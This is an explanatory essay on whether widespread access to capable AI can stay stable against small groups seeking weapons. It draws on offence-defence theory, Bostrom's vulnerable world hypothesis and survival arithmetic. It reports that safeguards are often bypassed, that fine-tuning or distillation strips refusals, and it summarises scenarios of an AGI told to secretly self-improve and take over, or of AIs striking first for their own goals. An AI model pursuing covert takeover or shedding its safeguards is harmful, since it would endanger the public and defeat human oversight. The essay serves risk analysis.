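# Can broad access to capable AI stay stable if it helps small groups build new weapons?

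## The question and the ideas it depends on

General-purpose AI models are programs that write software, answer science questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies build the most capable models, known as the frontier. Other developers catch up after a delay, and some publish their models for anyone to download. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the best downloadable models less than a year behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service.

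Suppose three AI labs today have models that can find serious flaws in almost any software or guide a beginner through difficult laboratory work. Next year, a stranger runs an equally capable model on a home computer, where no company can see what they ask it. Most people with such a model will do something useful with it, or nothing much. A few may want to cause harm that until now required a state or a large team of experts. The question is whether a world in which almost anyone has such a model can stay safe over the long run, or whether some small actor (a lone individual, a criminal gang or a terrorist group) will eventually cause that kind of harm.

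Software companies, hospitals and police forces have the same model as the small groups that might use it to build weapons, so whether broad access stays stable depends on how both sides use it.

### The offence-defence balance

Scholars of war between states called this kind of comparison the offense-defense balance long before AI. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) treats a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis as the foundation of the concept. Jervis asked separately how much a country must spend on defence to offset its neighbour's spending on attack, and how much a country gains by moving first. In 1914 European governments thought that both answers favoured attack. They remembered Bismarck's short, decisive wars and feared being second to mobilise. The fighting showed that trenches and machine guns favoured defence, but the governments'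 belief had already helped to start the war.

Critics complained that nobody could define the offense-defense balance, let alone measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) replied in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* by defining it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They also wanted to treat Jervis's question of timing as a separate idea, first-strike advantage, and Garfinkel and Dafoe follow them.

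A ratio about territory does not fit a cyberattack or an epidemic, so Garfinkel and Dafoe generalised it. Let A be what the attacker invests, D what the defender invests, and S how far the attack succeeds. The expected success is some function of the two investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Now fix a level of success S\* that matters, say an even chance of breaking in. The balance is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that reaches that level:

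R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S\*}

A larger R means an easier attack. Glaser and Kaufmann use the inverse ratio. If the defender spends $1 million and the attacker needs $3 million, R is one third. Small actors become dangerous only where R is very large. For example, a group with $100,000 can defeat a society that spends $1 billion defending against the same harm only if R reaches 10,000. The wealth of states and large companies is therefore a real protection, but how much it protects depends on R, which varies by type of attack.

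For this reason Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offence-defence balance, one that holds for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that a cyberattack needs a laptop, whereas a new biological weapon needs access to a laboratory and a radiological weapon needs radioactive material. An AI model removes a shortage of skill in all three cases, but that shortage was the main obstacle only for the cyberattack.

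The target matters as much. Murphy and Stone compare "leading-edge" organisations, such as Google, which look for flaws in their own software and fix them quickly, with "trailing-edge" ones, which run old software and have understaffed security teams. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The ratio R describes what a defender's money can buy, so it is no reassurance to a firm that spends almost nothing on defence because attackers have so far ignored it.

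### Three claims that run together

People arguing about AI and security often move from the claim that AI helps attackers to the claim that it helps them more than it helps defenders, and then to the claim that this advantage will last. Each claim needs its own evidence. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers break in, but the company that wrote the software can run the same model first and fix the flaws it finds. The side that gains more this year may also gain less than the other in five years, when the models are stronger and both sides use them heavily.

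Uplift measures whether AI helps attackers, and by how much. It is the extra success an actor has with AI, compared with the same actor using the other tools available. For example, if 100 beginners try a hard laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, 5 might succeed. If 100 similar beginners also have an AI model, 15 might succeed. The uplift is then 10 percentage points, or a tripling of the success rate. If the comparison group had no tools at all, perhaps only 1 would succeed, and the difference would be 14 points. That would overstate the model's uplift, because 4 of those points come from the textbooks and the search engine.

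The choice of comparison can also understate the risk. Bengio and colleagues discuss "marginal risk", the danger that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, and warn that small additions compound. In the invented example, five releases in a row that each raised the success rate by 2 points would take it from 5 to 15, though no single release would have looked alarming. These figures cover only attackers, so they don't show how much defenders gained in the same period.

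Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the balance between attacker and defender scales, meaning whether one side's advantage lasts as both invest more. They give the example of a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall is worth little because an attacker can walk round it, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much. In their simple models of ground invasion and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, rising investment by both sides benefits the attacker at first and the defender later.

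A toy calculation shows why. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search equally hard, so that each independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which number 100 × p × (1 − p) on average.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
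| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | about 1 |

Better tools increase the danger until the defender has covered most of the possible points of attack, and reduce it after that. This result assumes that the number of flaws is fixed and that the defender repairs the ones it finds. Murphy and Stone doubt both assumptions, because real systems keep changing and even a repair can introduce a new flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves think missile defence probably does not follow the pattern. Much of the later disagreement is about whether defenders in a given domain can ever cover every point of attack, or whether new ones appear faster than they can work. Even a balance that favours defence is not enough for stability, which requires the yearly chances of catastrophe to add up to a small total over all future years.

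### New weapons, old weapons and new tactics

AI could help a small group do harm in three different ways, and a control that works against one may be useless against another.

Capable AI could help a small group make a new weapon, such as a pathogen with properties no natural strain has. Defenders would then start without a vaccine, a test or any practice in responding to it.

AI could also make an old weapon easier to produce. German chemists discovered the nerve agent sarin in 1938, and in 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released it on the Tokyo underground. The sect needed trained chemists to make it. If a model can replace part of that training, more groups will get closer to making a weapon, but they will still need ingredients and equipment, and sellers can still check who is buying. Bengio and colleagues list existing measures for biology that include screening DNA orders for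 dangerous sequences and checking customers' identities.

A new tactic may need no special weapon. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 carried out a new plan with small blades and ordinary airliners, which export controls and laboratory inspections could not have stopped. But a tactic becomes much less effective once people have seen it, and airlines soon fitted stronger cockpit doors. A model that is good at planning might help with tactics even if its developer had removed every document about weapons from its training data, and an uplift test that covers only known weapons would not detect that help.

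### What shifts the balance, and how access spreads

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, carry the idea over from pairs of states to society as a whole. They regard AI as broadly neutral between attack and defence, and name six elements that tip it one way or the other:

- the raw capability of the system, both its breadth across fields and its depth within one
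- accessibility and control, meaning who may use the system as it stands
- adaptability, or how easily someone can modify it or transfer its skills to another model
- the manner of its release and the ease with which copies spread
- safeguards, including the monitoring of use
- the surrounding laws, institutions and international tensions

In the case of disinformation, a model with deep medical knowledge can write false health advice that fools a doctor, and it can also spot subtle errors in such advice. Open access to the model's inner workings lets one person remove its filters and another quickly retrain it to detect a new kind of forgery. The same system can therefore favour attack in one domain and defence in another.

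Corsi and colleagues think that attackers often have a natural advantage, since exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than guarding them all. They add that this advantage grows with the number of exposed points, but they do not derive this, and it is hard to reconcile with Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that a defender can cover every exposed point. Their list also has no weights, and they leave measurement to future work, so an analyst can use it as a checklist but not to calculate who wins. Their most useful claim for the question of broad access is that tight control over access limits what anyone can do with a system, for good or ill, however capable the system is.

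How tight that control can be depends on how people get the model. When they use it through a public service, the model stays on the developer's machines, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and fix a fault for everyone at once. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past these safeguards at a high rate.

Open-weight release removes most of this protection. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run and alter the model in private. Hosting sites can take copies down, which stops casual users, but nobody can recall a copy that someone has already saved. Further training can also remove the model's tendency to refuse requests. The safeguard that lasts best is keeping harmful material out of the training data. According to Bengio and colleagues, this can be ten times as effective against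 such tampering as defences added after training, though it may weaken useful abilities.

Stealing a closed model's weights has much the same effect as releasing them openly, except that the thief may get a frontier model that its developer never prepared for release. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

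The remaining route, distillation, requires no weights. A developer collects the answers of a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival laboratories of doing it without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the student can pick up the teacher's skills without its safeguards. OpenAI also reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which makes especially good training material. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. These are OpenAI's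 own results, and they cover only hidden reasoning, while a student can also learn from ordinary answers.

A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, describes distillation as a way to preserve selected skills in a smaller system. It cannot reproduce everything a leading model does, and it still requires advanced computing power. The accused companies are also far from small. But distilled skills can spread further when a company publishes its model's weights. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation in training its model R1, whose weights DeepSeek published. If the allegation is right, some skills of closed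 American models became available to anyone who downloaded R1. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique.

| Route | Can the developer see misuse? | Can the developer cut off a user or repair a fault? | Do the original refusals hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Yes | Yes, for all users at once | Partly; determined users often get round them |
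| Open-weight release | No | No | No; further training can remove them |
| Theft | No | No | No; the thief can remove them |
| Distillation | Only while the copying goes on | Only by blocking the accounts that copy | The student need not inherit them |

Controls outside the model can work regardless of how an attacker got help. A company that screens DNA orders can stop a dangerous one whether the customer used a public AI service, a stolen model or a textbook. There are fewer such checkpoints for software weapons because the attacker has little to buy.

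### Five positions

Three of the positions in this debate are predictions. The bleakest is that rare attackers eventually succeed, because even a tiny yearly chance of catastrophe adds up to near certainty if it never falls. Another is that once AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, a small lead may grow so fast that whoever attacks first wins, which makes waiting dangerous. The hopeful one is that broad access stays stable and protects more than it endangers, because defenders have the same models as attackers and far more resources.

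The other two are proposals. The first, staged access, would give each new capability to vetted defenders before the public gets it, so that they can fix weaknesses before others can exploit them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this differential access. The second would keep the most capable AI from the general public altogether. Its supporters argue that for some capabilities, no head start would give defenders enough time.

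## The argument that rare attackers eventually succeed

The case for pessimism starts from invention in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial inventions) or grey (mixed blessings and moderate harms). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

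Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard would have tried to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. A government might close the physics departments, but the expelled students would work out the reason. Some people would hide their glass and batteries if the government tried to confiscate them. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities.

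The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

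- States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve shared problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

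His general remedies are far stronger policing and global governance, meant to remove the first two features. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for the few people who want it | Easy nukes |
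| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use a destructive capability | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe |
| 2b | A great many people gain from doing slight damage that adds up | A much worse version of global warming |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk and causes devastation by accident | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter |

Small groups matter most for Type 1, where a weapon that is harder to make can pose the same threat if it is more destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use that year to make a germ that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

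### Why an obedient AI does not remove the danger

Bostrom's hypothesis does not depend on AI, but Michael Nielsen (2025) connects the two in *ASI existential risk*. By artificial superintelligence (ASI), he means systems that outperform people at almost any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks the danger lies in the power these systems provide, whoever uses it, whereas much of the public argument is about whether they would escape human control. An AI that does what its user asks will also do what a doomsday cult asks.

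Nielsen fears a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. This is more extreme than Bostrom's black ball, which may be expensive and difficult to make. Human scientists might take centuries to find such a recipe, or never do so. ASI could find it quickly and then help people with little training carry it out.

Nielsen argues that the obvious safeguard, training AI systems to refuse dangerous requests, is harder to maintain than unrestricted truth-seeking. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, and experiments can show whether a system has met it. A guardrail requires people to agree on which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and they disagree and change their minds. Armies, open-source groups and people who value knowledge for its own sake will draw the line in different places. Dangerous knowledge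 also can't be cleanly separated from the rest. Quantum mechanics helped to produce semiconductors and much of molecular biology, as well as nuclear weapons.

Nielsen also criticises alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. His example is a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product, and its success helped start a race towards more powerful systems. He accepts that such work reduces some risks, but thinks it also brings dangerous capabilities closer while the institutions that might contain them lag behind.

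His comparison shows that an unrestricted system is easier to specify than a restricted one, but not who could afford to build it. Nielsen expects the first ASI to be extremely expensive and cheap ones to follow, so the danger from small groups depends on how long the cheap ones take to arrive. Until then, even imperfect refusals keep some people from becoming capable attackers, and defenders can use that time.

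### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that N actors are capable of a catastrophic attack, that each tries in a given year with probability p, and that an attempt succeeds with probability s. If they act independently, the chance that the world gets through T years without a catastrophe is

(1 − ps)^(NT)

With 1,000 capable actors and a period of 100 years, the exponent is 100,000. Keeping the total risk below 10% requires ps to stay below about one in a million. ps would equal one in a million if, for example, each actor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in any year and each attempt had a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding. With 100,000 capable actors, ps would have to stay below about one in 100 million. AI can increase N by replacing training and increase s by improving attempts, even if nobody becomes more violent.

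*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) presents a model of this kind for biotechnology. It combines p and s into a single P, the yearly chance that a given capable actor ends civilisation, by accident or on purpose. The median survival time is then about 0.7 / (N × P) years.

To estimate how large N might become, Sotos searched a database of medical research for papers on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.5 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. These people might be able to use a dangerous technique if somebody discovered one, though Sotos doesn't suggest that they could end civilisation now. If 10,000 of them became able to end it, and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year, civilisation would have a 1% chance of ending within ten years and a 50% chance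 within about 700. Growth in N shortens these times sharply. For example, a median of 600 years drops to about 190 if N rises by 1% a year.

Some actors are more dangerous than others. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) accounts for this by counting an actor as three if that actor is three times as likely as an ordinary one to end civilisation. By this rule, one actor with a 5% yearly chance adds as much risk as 50,000 actors with a one in a million chance each. The total risk can therefore depend on a few determined people, and an average over all biologists would hide this. Sotos concludes that a hostile superintelligence would add little risk in a world where tens of thousands of people could already end civilisation with the help of narrower software. That conclusion depends on his values for N and P, which he chose as illustrations.

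In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) ask whether the many weak actors or the few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. They treat an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, and they assume that powerful actors are rare but do better at each step. They conclude that the most likely culprit in any biological attack is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits.

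Suppose, for illustration, that one expert team has a 95% chance of completing each step of an attack, and 100 amateurs each have a 50% chance. If the attack has ten steps, the team succeeds 60% of the time and the amateurs average 0.1 successes in total. If it has three steps, the team succeeds 86% of the time and the amateurs average more than 12 successes in total. An AI model that does several of the steps for its user could therefore shift most of the danger from states to small groups. This is also a reason to use controls such as customer checks, because adding a step that amateurs fail half the time halves their average number of successes.

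### The test of stability

Any constant hazard, however small, ends in catastrophe if it lasts long enough. At 1% a year, the world has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. But the hazard can change. If h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on, the chance of surviving for ever is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) × …

Provided catastrophe is not certain in any single year, this product stays above zero only if the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite.

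| Yearly hazard | Sum over all years | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | Infinite | 37% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every decade | 0.14 | 87% | 87% |
| 1%, halving every century | 1.4 | 49% | 24% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33% …) | Infinite | 95% | 0 |

A world can pass the test and still be very dangerous if its hazard falls too slowly, as in the third row. The world in the fourth row fails the test but has about an 87% chance of lasting a million years. For anyone concerned with the next few centuries, the sum over those centuries matters more than whether the infinite sum converges.

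The test also shows how much defenders would have to achieve as capability spreads. If the number of capable actors doubled every five years, it would quadruple in a decade. For the hazard to halve over that decade, each actor's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would have to fall to an eighth of its starting value.

### Whether defence can bring the hazard down

Societies usually let people innovate and deal with problems as they appear. Nielsen thinks this has worked for thousands of inventions and will keep working in the short term. He also gives a sceptic's argument that people in 5000 BCE would have predicted widespread destruction if told that their descendants would each have 1,000 times as much destructive power, because they would not have foreseen the rule of law or the separation of powers. But he worries that ASI will improve faster than institutions can adapt.

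Sotos thinks defenders would have to respond again and again. Each new kind of attack may need its own defence, and developing a vaccine, for example, is not enough if nobody can produce and distribute it in time. If a new weapon appears every ten years, and each carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe before defenders neutralise it, the world has about a 61% chance of surviving a thousand years. Over longer periods that chance keeps falling towards zero, even though defenders neutralise almost every weapon before it causes a catastrophe. To pass the test of stability, they would have to make dangerous new weapons steadily rarer, or neutralise each one faster than the last. A general defence that worked against many weapons at once could do this.

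Nielsen gives fire as an existing example of cheap destruction. Anyone can start a fire, and a single one can kill many people and cost billions of dollars. He cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and lost $55 billion to fire. A society can evidently live with such a destructive tool if it spends heavily on defence. But people have had millennia to develop building rules and fire services, and they might have only months to prepare for a weapon that an AI model helps someone invent.

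### How many people want mass killing

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of about 8 billion people, that would be more than 8,000. He infers this from the diversity of human character and offers no count.

The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the Tokyo sarin attack. It began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with considerable scientific expertise. According to Nielsen, the leaders at first only predicted an apocalypse that their followers would survive, but set out to cause it after they failed to win political power in 1990. They ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought an Australian sheep station to prospect for uranium. Most members knew nothing of this, so Aum should count as one or a few capable actors in the arithmetic, not 10,000.

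Aum's leaders wanted to kill far more people than they did. Police found enough sarin to kill over four million people, according to a historian whom Nielsen quotes, but Aum's attacks killed dozens. Aum also released *B. anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, in Tokyo, but *Prioritizing Risks and Uncertainties from Intentional Release of Selected Category A Pathogens* records that these releases infected nobody. In 1984 a different group contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon and infected 750 people, but its aim was to influence an election. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed 5.

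Many more people have had relevant skills than have misused them. Swiss life scientists who took part in the project behind *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* pointed out that molecular tools had been available for years, and that only the 2001 anthrax letters amounted to large-scale misuse of research. If Sotos's 180,000 experienced authors stand for the skilled population, one attack in 20 years, or 3.6 million person-years, implies a yearly rate of very roughly one in 4 million per person. Sotos suspects that even one in a million is too low for biologists who know how to collapse civilisation. A single attack is far too little evidence to settle the rate, and the 2001 attacker was not trying to end civilisation.

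The record also comes from people who went through long training, among supervisors and colleagues who might have noticed something wrong. AI could give similar skill to people without that training or oversight. If impulsive or isolated people are more likely to attack, p will be higher among these new actors than it was among scientists.

Bostrom doubts that persuading or treating potential attackers would help much. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. If the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100,000, and 10,000 people are willing, the chance that there are enough of them is 80%. With 5,000 willing people, it is still 74%. In the survival formula, by contrast, halving N halves the yearly hazard when that hazard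 is small. Prevention therefore achieves the most when few people are willing and capable, and very little when there are thousands.

### Whether the actors are independent

Attackers read the same news, may use the same models and face the same police. One attack may inspire imitators, as Bostrom would expect after the first use of an easily made nuclear weapon, or it may prompt governments to tighten controls for everyone. If attacks come in clusters, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives for the same average number of attacks, because more years pass without any. But the years with attacks are worse, because defenders face several at once.

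Uncertainty about something common to all the actors, such as whether a civilisation-ending weapon is physically possible, matters more. Sotos states that letting P vary around its average would make survival less likely than in his basic model. He is right if the actors differ from one another, but uncertainty about a shared factor makes survival more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such a weapon is possible and creates a 2% yearly hazard, and a 50% chance that it is impossible. The average hazard is 1%. A known 1% hazard would leave a 37% chance of surviving a century, falling towards zero in the long run. With the mixture, the chance is 57% after a century and never falls below 50%. Eventual catastrophe is close to certain only if the weapon is possible and the hazard does not fall.

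### Whether such a weapon exists

Nielsen acknowledges that nobody yet knows a recipe for ruin. His candidates include an engineered virus, nuclear weapons simple enough for amateurs to build, and mirror bacteria. Amateurs would still need fissile material, and their nuclear weapons would not end humanity unless their use set off a larger war. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Several scientists who had been working towards mirror life have publicly given it up because of the danger. Nielsen describes a long exchange with an acquaintance who considers a vulnerable world extremely unlikely, and says that neither of them could prove his case.

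Past attacks suggest a much lower risk than Sotos's examples do. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* extrapolates from past biological and chemical attacks, which become about three times rarer for each tenfold rise in casualties. This gives a chance of about 0.000014 that a given attack kills more than 5 billion people, or roughly one such catastrophe every 70,000 years if there is one attack a year. Sotos gets a median survival time of 231 years if each of 3,000 biologists has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, which implies a yearly hazard about 200 times as high. The extrapolation holds only if future attackers resemble past ones, who had no capable AI, while Sotos assumes a weapon that no past attacker had, so neither estimate shows whether AI will make that weapon possible.

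The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable to anything like easy nukes. He also warns against relying too heavily on governance as the cure. David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argues that a civilisation may grow so complex that it becomes fragile, and then collapse without any single black-ball invention. Sotos argues that a densely populated world depends on infrastructure and finely tuned industry, so an attacker who disrupted these might cause a collapse with a weapon that killed few people directly, a danger that a search for weapons that could kill billions would miss.

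## The argument that self-improving AI rewards whoever attacks first

The argument about rare attackers depends on some people wanting to kill on a huge scale. Self-improving AI could give even people without that desire a reason to attack. If several people each control an AI that can build better AI, any of them might attack for fear that another will attack first.

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), alignment researcher Seth Herd describes how this might happen. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. He assumes that researchers solve alignment, at least well enough that an AGI reliably does what its user intends. He also assumes that AI improves fairly gradually, so that no single system suddenly gets far ahead of the rest.

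### From obedient AI to a first strike

Herd expects the first AGIs to obey whoever controls them, not to serve humanity as a whole. People who run AI projects tend to like power, and they prefer their own values to an average of everyone's. Herd also thinks an AGI that follows instructions is easier to build and to correct when something goes wrong, which will give them a good excuse for choosing one. One of his readers added that anyone with an open-weight model trained to have good values can retrain it to just obey, with little loss of ability.

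He then argues that nobody will use the first AGI to stop the others. Writers on AI risk call such a step a "pivotal act", and a common example is destroying all the world's advanced AI chips. Herd doubts that an early AGI could do anything so decisive. Its owners would have to hack into rival projects to sabotage them, then watch the whole world for new projects. This might fail, or start a nuclear war. Company leaders may not have the nerve to try. A government is more likely to try, but the risk of war would be greater. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* gives another reason to expect restraint. It argues that planning to shut down rivals by force harms the institutions that adopt the plan, and that successful AI labs do not seem to have adopted it.

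If nobody stops the others, self-improving AGI spreads. Herd means AGI that can improve itself without human help, even manufacturing its own hardware. That requires robots about as capable as people. In 2024, he expected such robots within ten years. A reader objected that an early AGI would still need either a large cluster of commercial chips, which is hard to hide, or ultra-precise manufacturing, which is extremely difficult with only human-level intelligence. Herd accepted that this would delay the danger, but worried that the delay would make people complacent about letting AGI spread.

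In Herd's scenario, somebody eventually tells their AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. The AGI builds factories that can build more factories, underground or far from Earth. It uses them to become more intelligent and to develop new weapons, and strikes when it has one that works. Better network security would not prevent this, because the attacker does most of the work outside other people's networks. Herd's examples of attacks range from drone strikes on rivals' data centres to making the Sun explode. Nobody knows how to do that, but his argument holds if any one method works.

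Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody betrayed anyone. The players face this dilemma only once, so nobody can punish a betrayal later. Herd expects the worst person to move first, since decent people will hesitate to order a secret robot army or risk mass destruction.

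Discussion with readers changed his view of one premise. He came to think the danger was so obvious that the first groups with AGI probably would try to stop the others, even at great risk. He also concluded that a handful of very capable AIs controlled by a few governments might coexist for a time, but not indefinitely unless the AIs found a way to cooperate that no human has yet proposed. He hopes the first groups with AGI will impose a moratorium on further AGI and share its benefits widely.

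### Two other routes to the same conclusion

Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, asks which features of a weapon would make it necessary to stop rival AIs before they exist. He starts from a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills everyone with tiny self-copying machines, and looks for the properties that make it so dangerous. He finds three:

- Attack is easier than defence.
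- A small advantage in intelligence outweighs a large disadvantage in resources.
- The weapon is cheap or easy to develop without anyone noticing.

Tyre thinks a pre-emptive act is needed if some available weapon has the last property and at least one of the other two. To explain the second, he imagines a drone battle between two AIs, one 50% more intelligent than the other, and asks how many extra drones the weaker one would need to match it. If it needs only a few, wealth still protects defenders, but if it needs thousands, even a slightly more intelligent opponent may be unbeatable. Cost matters because it limits who can have a weapon. No state can reliably block a nuclear attack, but few actors have nuclear bombs because they are hard to make.

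He expects the conditions to hold because the attacker chooses where to fight. If defence is stronger in 99 kinds of conflict and attack in one, an attacker will choose that one. The defender therefore has to guard every front, which *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) calls the "many-to-one" problem. Even if defence is ahead everywhere at first, Tyre expects each new generation of AI to "re-roll the dice" by discovering technologies. For example, if every generation had a 10% chance of producing a cheap weapon with no defence, the chance of at least one such weapon would be 65% after ten generations and 88% after twenty.

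That calculation treats each generation as independent of the last, but some defences carry over, and new technology may also defend against older weapons. Tyre reports a reader's objection that attackers can already choose among many methods, yet Russia failed to conquer Ukraine. In the First World War, German submarines badly damaged Allied shipping, but Germany still lost. Tyre replies that states usually want to take territory or wealth, not to annihilate their enemy, and that Russia's nuclear weapons could destroy Ukraine. He also suspects that history books contain few very one-sided conflicts because such conflicts end quickly or never start. He is unsure how strong these replies are.

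Steven Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* reaches a similar conclusion. According to Herd, Byrnes focuses on AIs that have stopped obeying anyone and attack in the near term, before people have strengthened their computer networks and institutions. The central danger is that such an AI triggers a full nuclear exchange. Herd finds this less likely than his own scenario because he expects AGIs to follow instructions and the first people who have them to avoid apocalyptic attacks.

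| Author | Who attacks | Why the attack succeeds | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herd | A person with an obedient AGI | It grows very fast in secret | Others find it early, or grow just as fast |
| Tyre | A powerful AI pursuing its own goals | It needs only one cheap or secret weapon that defenders cannot match | Defence works on every front, or all such weapons are costly and visible |
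| Byrnes, as Herd describes him | An AI that nobody controls | Society has not yet prepared | AIs reliably obey, or society prepares in time |

### A model of reciprocal fear

The economist Thomas Schelling described how two sides that both prefer peace can still go to war, because each fears a surprise attack and knows the other does too. A hypothetical example shows when this would happen between two holders of self-improving AI.

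Suppose each holder values peace at 10, winning at 12 and losing at 0. Let q be the chance that whoever strikes first wins, so that striking is worth 12q. Let r be the chance that the rival will strike first if this holder waits. To keep things simple, assume that a holder who suffers a first strike always ends up with 0, since even a failed attack ruins both sides. Waiting is then worth 10(1 − r), and striking is better when

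12q > 10(1 − r), or equivalently r > 1 − 1.2q

| Chance that the first striker wins | Value of striking | Striking is better if the chance of a rival's strike exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.8 | 0% (it is better even if the rival is certain to wait) |
| 80% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 60% | 7.2 | 28% |
| 40% | 4.8 | 52% |

If the first striker wins 90% of the time, each holder does better by striking whatever the rival does, which makes this a true prisoner's dilemma. At 60%, two holders who trust each other both do best by waiting. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. With these values, Herd's comparison to a prisoner's dilemma is right only if the first striker wins more than 83% of the time. Below that, whether war breaks out depends on what the holders believe about each other.

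Each side's fear of attack can increase the other's. In the 60% case, a holder that sees a 20% chance that its rival is aggressive will wait, because 20% is below the 28% threshold. But a peaceful rival might also strike out of fear. If the holder thinks one in eight peaceful rivals would do so, the total chance of a strike rises to 30%, and the holder attacks, even though it wanted peace and its rival probably did too.

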